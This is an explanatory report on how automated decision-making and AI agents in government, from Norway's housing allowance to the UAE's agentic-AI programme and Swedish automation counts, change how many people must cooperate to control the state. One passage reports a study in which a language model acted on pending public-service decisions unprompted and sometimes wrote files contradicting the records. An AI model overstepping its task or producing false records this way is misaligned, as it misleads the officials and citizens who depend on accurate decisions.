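# How AI execution of government functions changes who controls the state

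## Digitized records, automated decisions and AI agents

Most people deal with the state through decisions about their own case, such as a benefit, a permit, a tax bill or a parking fine. The execution of such a decision is the step that puts it into effect, such as paying, refusing, licensing or detaining. For most of the history of modern government, an official performed that step. Public offices began using computers in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly to store files and print letters. Much of government still works this way, using digitized records, which are information in a computer system that a human official still has to act on.

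In many tax and benefit offices, software now also performs the last step of a case, and since 2024 some governments have begun giving work to AI systems that can handle cases nobody wrote a rule for. Rulers have always needed officials to carry out their orders, and officials can refuse or delay. If software carries out the orders instead, the people who control the software may need far less help from anyone else.

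### One housing-benefit claim

Norway's housing allowance illustrates the difference between digitized records, automated decisions and AI agents well because it is simple and has long been automated. Husbanken, the Norwegian state housing bank, pays it monthly to people with low incomes and high housing costs. Nearly 156,000 households received just over 3.1 billion kroner in 2024, according to *Bostøtten i 2025*. Suppose a self-employed taxi driver who rents a flat applies for it, and four different offices could handle the claim. The first two offices draw on the history of Dutch student grants, the third works as the Norwegian system does today, and the fourth is hypothetical.

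In the first office, a digital file holds the application, the accounts and the rent contract. A caseworker opens it, decides whether the driver qualifies and for how much, and orders the payment. The caseworker is a street-level official, meaning one who decides individual cases and usually deals with the people concerned. The caseworker also has discretion, which is room to choose how, when or whether to apply a rule. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch officials who once awarded student grants used their discretion. A department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. Officials gave women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. They also phoned students to ask how they were doing. A superior had to sign their decisions, so at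 least two people could stop a payment, and the file kept their names.

The second office adds software that calculates an amount from the driver's reported income and recommends it to the caseworker. The office pays nothing until the caseworker accepts, so formally the caseworker can still stop the payment. The Dutch grant officers had reached this point by the early 1980s, and Bovens and Zouridis report that in practice the officers just pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

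Human review means that a person examines an automated result, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. The Dutch officers seem to have been closer to rubber-stamping, which means approving automated results without examining them enough to find errors. The two are hard to tell apart from the record, which holds only a proposal, an approval and perhaps a time. The override rate, the share of automated results that reviewers change, is a rough indicator, though a low rate may also mean that the software is good. *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making* (Weitzenboeck, 2021) explains that, under European data-protection guidance, a person's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision. On one reading quoted in the paper, a decision in an official's name is still solely automated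 if the official never actively assessed it.

In the third office, software applies fixed rules to decide applications and make payments. This is the Norwegian system, and Weitzenboeck dates its first version to the early 1970s. The municipality registers the driver's application, or approves it if it came in online. After that, no employee needs to handle it. Every month, according to Husbanken's *Data protection for people applying for housing allowance*, the bank collects the household's details from the population register, its income from the tax administration and further data from other public bodies. The software then calculates the entitlement, issues a decision and pays. If the driver earns too much in April, the software refuses the application and reassesses it in May. After three refusals in a row, the driver has to reapply, according to Husbanken's *Am I entitled to housing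 allowance?* A later automated check compares the payments with corrected income data and, if they don't match, produces another decision to settle the difference.

Each of these is an automated decision, meaning that software produces it and puts it into effect with no human acting on the individual case. Norway's local-government ministry (Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet) described the system in its 2024 consultation paper *Forslag til endringer i bostøtteloven*. Every housing-allowance decision except those on appeals is calculated mathematically, without discretion, and in some periods there are more than 1.5 million a year. The ministry conceded that, decades after the automation began, Husbanken still lacked the specific legal basis that European law requires for such decisions. Norway's parliament, the Storting, did not approve amendments on automated housing-allowance decisions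 at first reading until 5 June 2026 (Stortinget, *Lovvedtak 71*, 2026).

Nobody reviews the calculation before the money is transferred. The driver can ask for a manual review afterwards, and the people who maintain the software can change or halt it for everyone at once. The record is in some ways better than the caseworker's, since an auditor with the same data and rules could rerun the calculation. But Husbanken logs what its employees do in a case, and in most months no employee does anything, so the record shows no deciding official.

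Fixed rules suit this benefit because registers hold nearly all the information the rules require. The ministry's draft barred automated decisions based on discretionary criteria unless the outcome is beyond doubt, and postponed using AI for harder judgments until more specific rules exist. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, similarly automates only matters that are "completely indisputable" and uses no machine learning to decide them.

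### Where the caseworker's discretion went

Bovens and Zouridis give the best-known account of how a government office becomes automated. It starts as a street-level bureaucracy, where case managers are the core staff and handle every case themselves. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that increasingly makes the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, system designers are the core staff, and no one handles individual cases unless a citizen complains.

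Bovens and Zouridis describe how an office that wants to automate one step has to standardize the steps before it. A template for the decision letter requires a fixed set of possible decisions, which requires a standard way of assessing cases, which in turn determines the facts the office has to collect. In the Dutch student-grant office this process took about thirty years. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters. In 1986 a new law laid down the assessment in detail, form processors replaced the grant officers, and the computer made the decisions. By the late 1990s applicants were entering their own data, and the form processors were being phased out too. Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning; under the system introduced that year, camera data led to a fixed fine with almost no human involvement.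 Politicians approved the budgets and the amended rules, but Bovens and Zouridis found that there was never an explicit debate about whether to make the change.

Bovens and Zouridis's central claim is that discretion persisted under automation but passed to different officials. Someone still has to turn statutes into code, and vague statutory terms leave questions open, such as who counts as a member of a driver's household or which month's income matters. System-level officials, who design, configure or maintain the software that decides cases, answer these questions once for every claimant. Their answers are sometimes legally wrong. An administrative court rejected the way designers of the Dutch student grant software had translated the rules on travel expenses into code. Bovens and Zouridis asked who checks "the developers and their systems".

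Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, judged that the engineers' freedom had if anything grown since 2000. But they also cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that frontline officials in system-level offices kept some room for interpretation, though the software hid it. This seems right wherever officials still type in the facts and can thereby shape the result, but it applies little to the taxi driver, whose data mostly come straight from registers.

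Bovens and Zouridis limited their 2002 account to large "decision-making factories" that apply if/then rules. A decision tree is hard to write when a law only lists interests for an official to weigh, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would ever change in the same way.

### The same claim with an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a set goal over several steps, using other systems and tools, without a person directing each step. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) examined competing definitions in a February 2026 paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools to reach specific goals and adapts as circumstances change.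 The OECD uses "agentic AI" for a larger system of several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 OECD article by a working group on the use of such systems in government, describes a person setting the goal and the boundaries and leaving the steps to the system.

A June 2026 typology helps to place this among older software. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort the systems that governments use into five types, and they draw a line wherever a technical difference changes what officials, citizens or auditors can do:

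- Hand-coded systems run on rules that people wrote. The Norwegian allowance fits here.
- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still read them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores the risk of child abuse with a statistical model whose weights an auditor can inspect.
- Black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect.
- General-purpose systems, such as large language models, come trained for broad use, often by an outside company, so the agency no longer fully controls or sees how they came to behave as they do.
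- Agentic systems usually build on general-purpose ones and act over a series of steps.

Any of the first four could supply the recommendation in the second office. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that checking finished decisions is no longer enough with the fifth, and that someone has to be able to watch the process and interrupt it while it runs.

Suppose the driver's claim is complicated by facts that no register shows: a cousin registered at the flat sleeps there only two nights a week, and half the rent goes to the landlord in cash. Fixed rules would count the cousin as part of the household and perhaps refuse the claim, or pass the file to a human. In the fourth office, an agent is told to settle the claim under the housing-allowance law and has access to the registers, a mailbox and the payment system. It could write to the landlord, read the driver's bank statements, conclude that the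 cousin isn't really a household member, and pay. If the driver objected to the amount, the agent could answer the objection too. *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2026) describes a more limited agent that renews business licences and escalates only the cases that need human judgment.

Whoever set the agent's boundaries can stop the payment, for instance by requiring a person's approval above a certain sum, and so can anyone able to cut off the agent's access to the payment system. The agent might also refuse to pay if its developers built what some researchers call law-following AI, meaning an agent designed to refuse illegal actions even when the person it works for orders them. The record could be the fullest of the four, with every query and letter and a fluent explanation of the outcome, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation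 may not reflect the actual basis of the decision. In the Dutch grant office, a person first looked at a case when someone filed a formal objection. If an agent also answers objections, no person looks at the case at that point.

Agents add the ability to act in cases the rules don't cover. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) argues that older automation moved discretion into system design, whereas agents built on language models exercise it themselves. The study tested ten models on invented but realistic public-service records, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward plan. Under open-ended instructions, the models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told explicitly to write a summary, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half.

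Most of those models were small or already dated, so their passivity is probably weak evidence of how a model an agency could buy now would behave. A further test, which may be more informative, asked models to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the pending decisions in 87% of runs, far more often than the other models. In 35% of runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

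Even so, an agent that weighs circumstances imperfectly can do work that a decision tree can't do at all. Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to routine cases under if/then law, but automation can now extend beyond those cases.

### Who can change the decision

A control point is anything that lets someone change what a government function does, such as a rule file, a model, a credential or a contract. The cooperation requirement is the smallest number of people who must cooperate for an order to take effect.

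Suppose a minister wants to cut off housing benefit in a city that votes for the opposition, without changing the law. If caseworkers decide claims, the minister needs most of those who handle that city's claims and the superiors who sign for them, perhaps forty people in all. If software applies fixed rules, the minister needs a programmer to add a line of code excluding certain postcodes and whoever approves the release. If an AI agent decides, a sentence in its instructions might be enough, and writing it doesn't require a programmer. These numbers are invented, and how many people the minister needs depends on more than the technology. An agency can require five signatures for any software change, and frightened caseworkers may all do as the minister says.

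Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think AI could plausibly reduce the variety of moral outlooks among decision-makers and leave bureaucracies much less able to resist bouts of policy extremism. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that officials' differing outlooks correct one another and lead some of them to question instructions. They think the outcome depends on how governments design both the software and the institution around it, and that well-designed AI could make a bureaucracy easier to hold to account.

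Who controls an automated system is a separate question from how accurate or fair it is. Much of the argument about automated government concerns whether a system calculates the right amount or treats one group worse than another. Those are serious questions, and automation sometimes does well on them. Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet defends the Norwegian system partly because it treats everyone in the same situation alike, which the Dutch official watching the car park could not claim to do. But a system that pays every claim correctly one day can cut off a whole city the next, just as reliably, if someone changes the rule overnight. An error-prone system whose rules nobody can alter without parliament would serve claimants badly and be of little use to the minister. Control depends on who can change the rules and how many other people have to agree. The question here is whether taking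 people out of execution lets a few people steer the state.

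## Where governments have let AI decide or act since 2024

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its federal government to agentic AI within two years. The plan is probably the most ambitious of its kind, but very little of it was running by early December. The AI that residents can already use seems to come mostly from the country's seven emirates, which have their own governments, and especially from Abu Dhabi. In the United States, Kansas already uses software to settle some unemployment claims.

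### The Emirati target

The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, presented the plan after a cabinet meeting. As quoted in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he wants 50% of government sectors and services to use agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He added that AI models can already run a series of actions "without human intervention". Read literally, the plan would have AI agents make decisions alone across half of government sectors and services, as the agent does in the example of the taxi driver's housing claim.

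It's hard to tell what would count as half, though. The April announcement refers to sectors, services and operations. The cabinet approved a strategy for the project on 25 November. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the state news agency's account in Gulf News, refers to operations, services and procedures using models "supported by" agentic AI. If an agent drafted letters and an official signed them, that would meet the November wording but hardly the April one. The difference may just be loose drafting, but neither text explains how to count a service. Passport renewals might count the same as a permit that ten companies a year apply for, so the government could reach 50% by converting many little-used services, or miss it after automating the few that handle most cases.

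Under the strategy, the government also wants to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time operations take by at least half, and improve the "quality and accuracy" of its outputs by 90%. The last figure doesn't mean much without a starting error rate and a way of measuring it.

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice-president who also chairs the Presidential Court, oversees the two-year project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. Throughout the project, the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the technology. An official who thinks an agent isn't ready for real cases therefore has a career reason not to say so.

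The UAE spent most of 2026 preparing. In May, Gergawi's team was still identifying what the change would require, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reported that more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August on using agents in strategy, policy and performance management. Huda Al Hashimi, a government official, described the workshop as the operational start of deployment and summarized the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", which sounds much more cautious than the prime minister did in April.

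The cabinet did approve one system for its own use in September. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects and make recommendations to ministers, who still decide. The assistants are also meant to follow up on decisions and their implementation, which may matter more for control than the advice does. A ministry can neglect an unwelcome order if nobody at the centre has time to check on it, but software can check on every order at once.

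At the same meeting, the cabinet reviewed figures showing that federal bodies had completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year through 1,633 digital services. People made these transactions online, but the total doesn't show how many an official decided, how many were processed under fixed rules, or whether an AI agent handled any.

### FedAI and Mira

The federal programme is supposed to run on two pieces of shared infrastructure, FedAI and its National AI Gateway. FedAI is a platform on which federal bodies can build, run and share agents, and the cabinet approved its launch together with the strategy. The gateway provides a single secure point of access, and the government wants at least 90% of its agentic systems to run inside secure government infrastructure. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the crown prince of Dubai announced the first 17 partners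 on 27 November. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the Emirati company Arabic.AI among them. It is unclear what each partner will supply or how much any ministry will depend on a single one.

A common gateway gives small agencies security they couldn't build alone, and an auditor could in principle find every agent's activity in one place. The gateway is also likely to become a control point for the whole federal government. Someone who wants to change how every ministry's system behaves might only have to control the gateway, depending on how its designers divide up the permissions, instead of getting into a separate system at each ministry.

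AI agents also need data. In April the Emirati cabinet approved two policies: one makes digital records the official source of core data, and the other has government collect information once and share it between agencies. Norway's housing allowance depends on similar links between registers. The Emirati plan would give agents this kind of access in many services at once.

The second piece is Mira, an assistant through which people will ask for government services in their own language. Officials expect it to identify the agency responsible for a resident's request, collect the information that government already holds, prepare the documents and process the requirements (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). The first services will be available from March 2027 and will include residency, identity documents, passport renewals,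 education and healthcare. The government aims to have all its services on Mira by the end of 2027, and the cabinet has instructed every federal body to connect to it.

Almost everything on that list comes before the decision. Someone renewing a residence permit would no longer have to find the right form, but the descriptions leave open whether an official, a fixed rule or an agent then grants or refuses the permit. Mira may only make it easier to deal with offices that otherwise work as they do now, or it may be where agents settle cases from beginning to end, as the April announcement implies.

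Early figures don't resolve this. The industry ministry is connecting 19 services to Mira and cutting transaction times from five days to five minutes, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*. The public can't use Mira until March, so the five-minute figure is probably a target or a test result. The government also held a public trial in December, which is a reasonable step before a launch. Visitors to GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai, were invited to try Mira services from 27 federal bodies, according to Ata (2026) in *UAE residents can now test the future of government services at GITEX*.

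### What already runs in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi's government is spending 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on digital services by 2027. Most residents already use its app, TAMM, which covers more than 1,000 services and added a feature called AutoGov in October 2025. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) reports that AutoGov renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments. Ruba Al Hassan, a director general in the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, said that for a car registration she enters her preferences, gives her consent and then forgets about it. Emirates 24|7's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) lists AutoGov, an assistant at Dubai's transport authority called Mahboub, and licence renewals in the emirate of Ajman as signs that AI is moving from answering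 questions to performing tasks.

AutoGov acts mostly in place of the applicant. It detects when a car's registration is about to expire, fills in the form and pays, all of which the resident used to do. Deciding whether the car qualifies for renewal is a separate step, and a fixed rule could probably handle it for routine renewals. Al Hassan says AutoGov is optional, so residents can still do the paperwork themselves.

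Paying fines automatically may weaken a small check on the authority that issues them. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes TAMM, an app that pays parking fines, sometimes before the resident asks. People who pay a fine by hand at least read it, and sometimes dispute it. If payment is automatic, they are less likely to notice a wrongly issued fine or a change in how the authority issues fines. Another TAMM feature strengthens residents' check on government. When a resident photographs a broken streetlight, the app sends the report to the right department, which can't close the request until the resident confirms the repair.

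The emirate's work with OpenAI involves AI more directly in official decisions. On 2 November 2026 the two signed an agreement on Abu Dhabi's Machine-Readable Government initiative. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot that converts government policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read. OpenAI's models then help officials check applications for permits and certificates against those rules. The pilot already covers food imports, in work with the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority, and runs on computers inside the country. Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and the government says officials keep oversight and make the final decisions.

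On paper this is the second office from the taxi driver's claim, where software recommends and a caseworker accepts. The traceable rule improves on what the Dutch grant officers had, since an official who doubts a result can look up the reason. But Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reports that the aim is to cut processing from days to minutes. Some of the delay surely comes from queues and missing documents, which software can reduce without officials reading each file less carefully. But if the time an official spends on each file also falls to a minute or two, officials could easily end up rubber-stamping the recommendations. The rate at which they override the software would help show which is happening.

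Whoever writes the machine-readable version of the rules will probably end up interpreting them, as the designers of the Dutch student-grant software did. If the official and the model both work from that version, neither is likely to detect where it differs from the original regulation.

Abu Dhabi could do all this quickly partly because its departments had little choice. Delegations from Europe and South Asia often ask Al Hassan how she got everyone to cooperate. She said that departments now agree on the shared goal before they meet: "There is no more fighting." Rashid attributes the progress partly to money and the authority to make departments take part, and Stanciuc argues that only an absolute monarchy could rebuild a state this way. The Emirates are therefore a good place to see how fast AI can take over execution, but a rather poor test of whether this concentrates power, because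 the rulers already held so much of it.

### Unemployment claims in Kansas

When the pandemic began, the Kansas Department of Labor was using technology from the 1970s. Calls rose from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day, and the system nearly collapsed. The state replaced it with a platform built in 29 months, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), which draws on reporting by Route Fifty. The new platform runs around the clock, while the old system was available only 65% of the time. About 90% of people seeking help can now get it online.

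In Kansas, machines now handle call transcription and "auto-adjudication", while workers concentrate on cases that need human judgment. In benefit offices, auto-adjudication usually means that software decides undisputed claims. If Kansas uses the word in this sense, software there is already making decisions about people's income, and it has more authority than Abu Dhabi has confirmed giving to any of its systems.

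How much control the software gives a governor depends on whether it can refuse a claim. If it approves simple claims and passes every doubtful one to a person, payment is faster, but a person still has to issue each refusal. If it can also refuse claims, a governor who wanted to cut off a group of claimants might need as little help as the Norwegian minister whose housing benefit runs on fixed rules. It's also unclear how much of the adjudication is AI in any modern sense, because fixed rules like Norway's could decide the claims.

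PYMNTS presents Kansas as part of a wider movement and lists court cases, prescriptions and permits among the other work that American states run through AI. These uses differ in how much the AI decides. Software that checks whether a permit application is complete leaves the decision to the permit office, while software that renews a prescription without a doctor makes a decision about someone's treatment.

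### How an agency could tell whether an agent is good enough

Before letting an agent decide anything, a government would want to test it. The usual method is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. In January 2026 some of the researchers behind the typology of government AI systems asked whether existing benchmarks would help. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew on seven theories from public administration and related fields to derive six criteria. Broadly, a benchmark should:

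- use individually meaningful tasks and join them into a process, so that a mistake in one step affects the next;
- use realistic tasks, in roughly the proportions in which they occur at work;
- include tasks from the public sector, or tasks under the same legal demands;
- report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly, as well as how often it succeeds.

They then used a language model, with experts validating the method, to assess 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. None met all the criteria. The largest gaps were in public-sector relevance and the range of measures reported.

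The demand for a whole process seems the most useful of these. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research on earlier failures, including the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. That research found that people had concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it. An agent could score well on deciding whether a food shipment meets the rules and still misread the importer's documents. They also argue that agents exercise some discretion whenever they select which information to include and how to present it. This applies to Abu Dhabi's pilot, where an official may base the final decision on information selected by a model.

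The headline result is a little less damning than it sounds, because a benchmark fails if it misses any one criterion, and Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately ignored how hard it would be to build one that meets them all. They also treat benchmarks as only one part of oversight. Kansas or Abu Dhabi could run an agent on thousands of its own past cases and compare the results with officials' decisions, which would probably be more informative than any public benchmark.

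### Which systems have real authority

The table starts with the system that appears to have the most authority over real cases now. It is unclear how many cases any of the systems has decided or handled. Some other well-known projects need to be assessed in the same way before anyone counts them as AI decision-making, because a launch or a job title doesn't establish who makes the decision. These are Albania's Diella, which the government has associated with public procurement; Ukraine's Diia.AI; the agents for Britain's GOV.UK website; and the trial of AI-assisted prior authorization, or approval before treatment, in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

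| System | What the AI does | Who decides or can override | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas unemployment claims | Appears to settle claims that raise no dispute | Staff decide cases that need judgment; whether software can refuse a claim is unclear | Running |
| AutoGov, Abu Dhabi | Renews licences, pays bills and books appointments for residents | Residents choose whether to use it; what approves a renewal is unclear | Running since October 2025 |
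| Food-import checks with OpenAI, Abu Dhabi | Checks applications against converted rules | Officials make the final decision | Pilot |
| Cabinet AI Adviser, UAE | Analyses policies, recommends and follows up | Ministers | Approved for use in September 2026 |
| Mira, UAE | Will identify services, prepare documents and process requirements | Unclear | Public trial; launch due in March 2027 |
| Federal 50% programme, UAE | Is meant to execute tasks and make decisions | Unclear | Announced; strategy and FedAI approved in November 2026 |

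## How much government decision-making runs without a human

No government appears to know what share of its decisions software makes without a human. Nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI, according to the OECD working group on agents in government, but this shows only that they use it somewhere. The usual public record is a list of AI systems. Nobody can calculate the share of decisions from such a list, because a single tax system may settle millions of cases a year and a large number of chatbots may settle none.

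Sweden has come closest to counting government decisions made without a human. In 2019, software at 13 Swedish agencies made 121 million decisions on its own, and none of that software used AI. The United States has an inventory of 3,611 government uses of AI, but no one can tell from it how many decisions any of them makes.

### The American inventory

US federal agencies have to list their AI use cases every year. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out the rules in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. For each one, agencies describe the problem the AI addresses and what it produces, and name the vendor. OMB doesn't ask how many decisions the AI makes or how often officials depart from its output.

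Agencies can also report 20 common uses of commercial software together rather than individually. These include drafting documents, sorting email and unlocking phones by face recognition. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* estimates the number of licences for these tools, which indicates roughly how many staff could be using them.

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 in April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases. The number known to be in use is probably lower. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's file, lists 1,040 deployed systems and 440 pilots, or 1,480 in total. Another 1,479 were still in development, and agencies had retired 314. The remaining 338 entries have none of these labels,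 and the total reaches 1,818 only if all of them are in use.

The growth rate is just as uncertain. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%, from a 2024 total of 1,757. ExecutiveGov's *OMB’s latest inventory shows rapid growth in federal AI use* gives the 2024 total as roughly 2,133, which makes the increase 69%. Some of the increase comes from better reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it started including research projects that it used to leave out, but a spokeswoman said its actual use of AI hadn't changed much.

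The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories of their AI use, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. The GAO, Congress's audit office, therefore had to exclude Defense when it reviewed the inventories of agencies using generative AI. The inventory also omits any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). These gaps probably have little effect on the total number of decisions, since a tax office makes far more than an intelligence agency. They matter more for who controls the state, because the exempt bodies conduct surveillance and use force.

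The "high-impact" label is the closest thing in the inventory to a list of systems that make decisions. Agencies are supposed to apply it when AI output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. They applied it to 445 entries, including some tools that don't seem to decide anything, such as a voice bot for call centres at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Another 110 entries were presumed to be high-impact, but agencies judged that they weren't. Many agencies justified this by saying that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

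Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an AI or a person is making a decision, because the AI often informs a person who then acts. A caseworker who presses a button to accept a calculated housing allowance formally makes the decision, so an agency could argue that either the caseworker or the AI decided. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to establish whether the AI is part of the process at all.

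Britain, the Netherlands and Canada also publish registers of algorithms or AI systems. These too list systems rather than individual decisions, so counting the entries wouldn't show what share of decisions is made without a human.

### Sweden's count of decisions

Thirteen Swedish state agencies reported to the national audit office that they had made 148 million decisions about individuals and businesses in 2019 (Riksrevisionen, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen*, 2020). Of these, 137 million belonged to processes that software could complete alone, and it did complete 121 million, or about 12 for every person in Sweden.

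The automation rate in these data depends on how it is calculated. Software made 82% of all the decisions, and 88% of those in the automated processes. Riksrevisionen also gives an average of 69% across the 112 automated processes, which is lower apparently because it gives every process equal weight, regardless of size. The auditors inferred from this average that officials decide almost a third of cases in these processes, but by their own totals, the share was about 12%.

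The 82% is probably too high for Swedish government as a whole. All 13 agencies had automated at least some of their decisions, and the audit didn't cover municipalities. The agencies also had to estimate their total number of decisions, because they don't normally compile it.

Much of this automation is old. Swedish agencies had automated at least 13 processes by 2000 and added 97 over the next two decades, but the earliest ones generally handle the most decisions. An inventory of AI systems would probably have left out all of them because they run on programmed rules. The amount of AI a government has bought is therefore a poor guide to how much of its work is done without officials.

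Officials still do part of the work in an automated process. The software runs checks and sends any case that fails one to a case handler, who can either decide it or fix the problem and return it for an automated decision. It isn't obvious whether a returned case should count as automated, since a person has worked on it but software issues the decision.

As with unemployment claims in Kansas, it also matters whether the software can refuse a claim. In 2019, software in Sweden decided 56% of 3.3 million claims for parental benefit, which supports parents who stay home with a child, but only an official could refuse a claim in full or in part. But changing the checks so that one group's claims sat in a queue might do nearly as much harm as refusing them, and require far fewer people than refusing them would.

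### What the newer Swedish figures leave out

The Swedish social insurance agency gave more recent shares in Försäkringskassan's *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026). The government had asked it to report changes in its degree of automation, and it replied that it has no established definition of the term. It reported what it could for each benefit:

| Benefit or task | Share handled by software alone, early 2026 |
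|---|---|
| Dental subsidy | About 99% of reported treatments |
| Parental benefit | About 74% of applications |
| Benefit for parents of a sick child | About 70% of applications |
| Support for people in job programmes | About 70% of cases, with about 25% partly automated |
| Payments for personal assistance | About 50%, with about 20% partly automated |
| Housing allowance | About 90% of final reconciliations, but no applications |
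| Sickness compensation, for lasting loss of work capacity | None |
| Reviews of contested decisions | None |

The share for parental benefit has clearly risen since 2019, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. An overall percentage for the agency would be misleading because it would give a dental subsidy the same weight as a decision on whether someone can ever work again, and there are far more dental subsidies. In January 2026, the agency still employed 9,605 case handlers and investigators to decide cases, out of 14,554 employees.

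Sweden handles housing-allowance applications by hand, while Norway has automated its own for decades, although both countries have had the technology. Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, says it has little room for more automation because its IT systems are old and it has already automated the benefits with the most cases. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate also blames the design of the rules and a shortage of reliable digital information, according to Försäkringskassan's (2026) reply to the inspectorate. In Norway, complicated law can keep automation too low at Nav, the welfare agency, according to an annex to a 2025–26 committee report in the Stortinget. Most of these obstacles limit software that follows fixed rules, and an AI agent that can read a medical certificate or ask a claimant a question might get around some of them.

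Software can also affect decisions that count as manual. *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar* (2024), a Swedish law article, examines SAMU, an AI tool that helps Försäkringskassan's staff find relevant information in medical certificates. Staff use it for sickness compensation and a similar benefit for young adults, and the agency lists decisions on both as manual. An official makes the decision, but the software may affect which parts of the certificate the official reads closely.

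The definition of a single decision can change how much automation is measured. If Norway's housing bank assessed each household once a year instead of every month, it would make about 90% fewer automated decisions, but the software would have just as much control over who gets paid. In Sweden, the number of incoming housing supplement cases rose when Försäkringskassan changed the benefit's system in 2025, because the statistics began to include automatic recalculations that the agency had already been making.

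### One million decisions

An invented example shows what readers could and couldn't learn from a national figure. Suppose a government makes a million decisions a year. Software makes 700,000 of them alone. In another 250,000, it recommends a result to an official, who accepts it 96% of the time. Officials make the remaining 50,000 without a recommendation.

Software formally decides 700,000 of the 1,000,000 cases, or 70%. Officials accept its recommendation in another 240,000, so its result stands in 94% of cases. A government would probably publish the 70% figure if it wanted to reassure people, though a critic would cite the 94%.

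The override rate doesn't show that software really decides 94% of cases. If the software is right 96% of the time, officials who check every file carefully will override it in 4% of cases, but officials who accept its decisions unless a claimant complains could have the same override rate.

An agency could find out more by having officials decide a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation. If they still reach the software's result 96% of the time, the recommendations probably aren't changing much. If they reach it only 80% of the time, seeing the recommendation changes the result in at least 16% of cases, which is 40,000 of the 250,000. That wouldn't prove that officials defer too much, because the changes might be correcting their mistakes. The agency would have to check whether the official's result or the software's was right in the cases where the two differed.

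Who controls these decisions depends mostly on what officials would do if someone changed the software for the worse. Officials who agree with good recommendations after reading the file might well object if the software suddenly started refusing everyone in an opposition city. Officials who never read the file would keep accepting its recommendations. Whoever controls the software therefore controls the 700,000 automated decisions and not much else if officials would object, but close to 950,000 if they wouldn't. The agreement rate from an ordinary year can't show which kind of officials the agency has, so it would have to test them with some deliberately wrong recommendations.

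### How many people can change the rule

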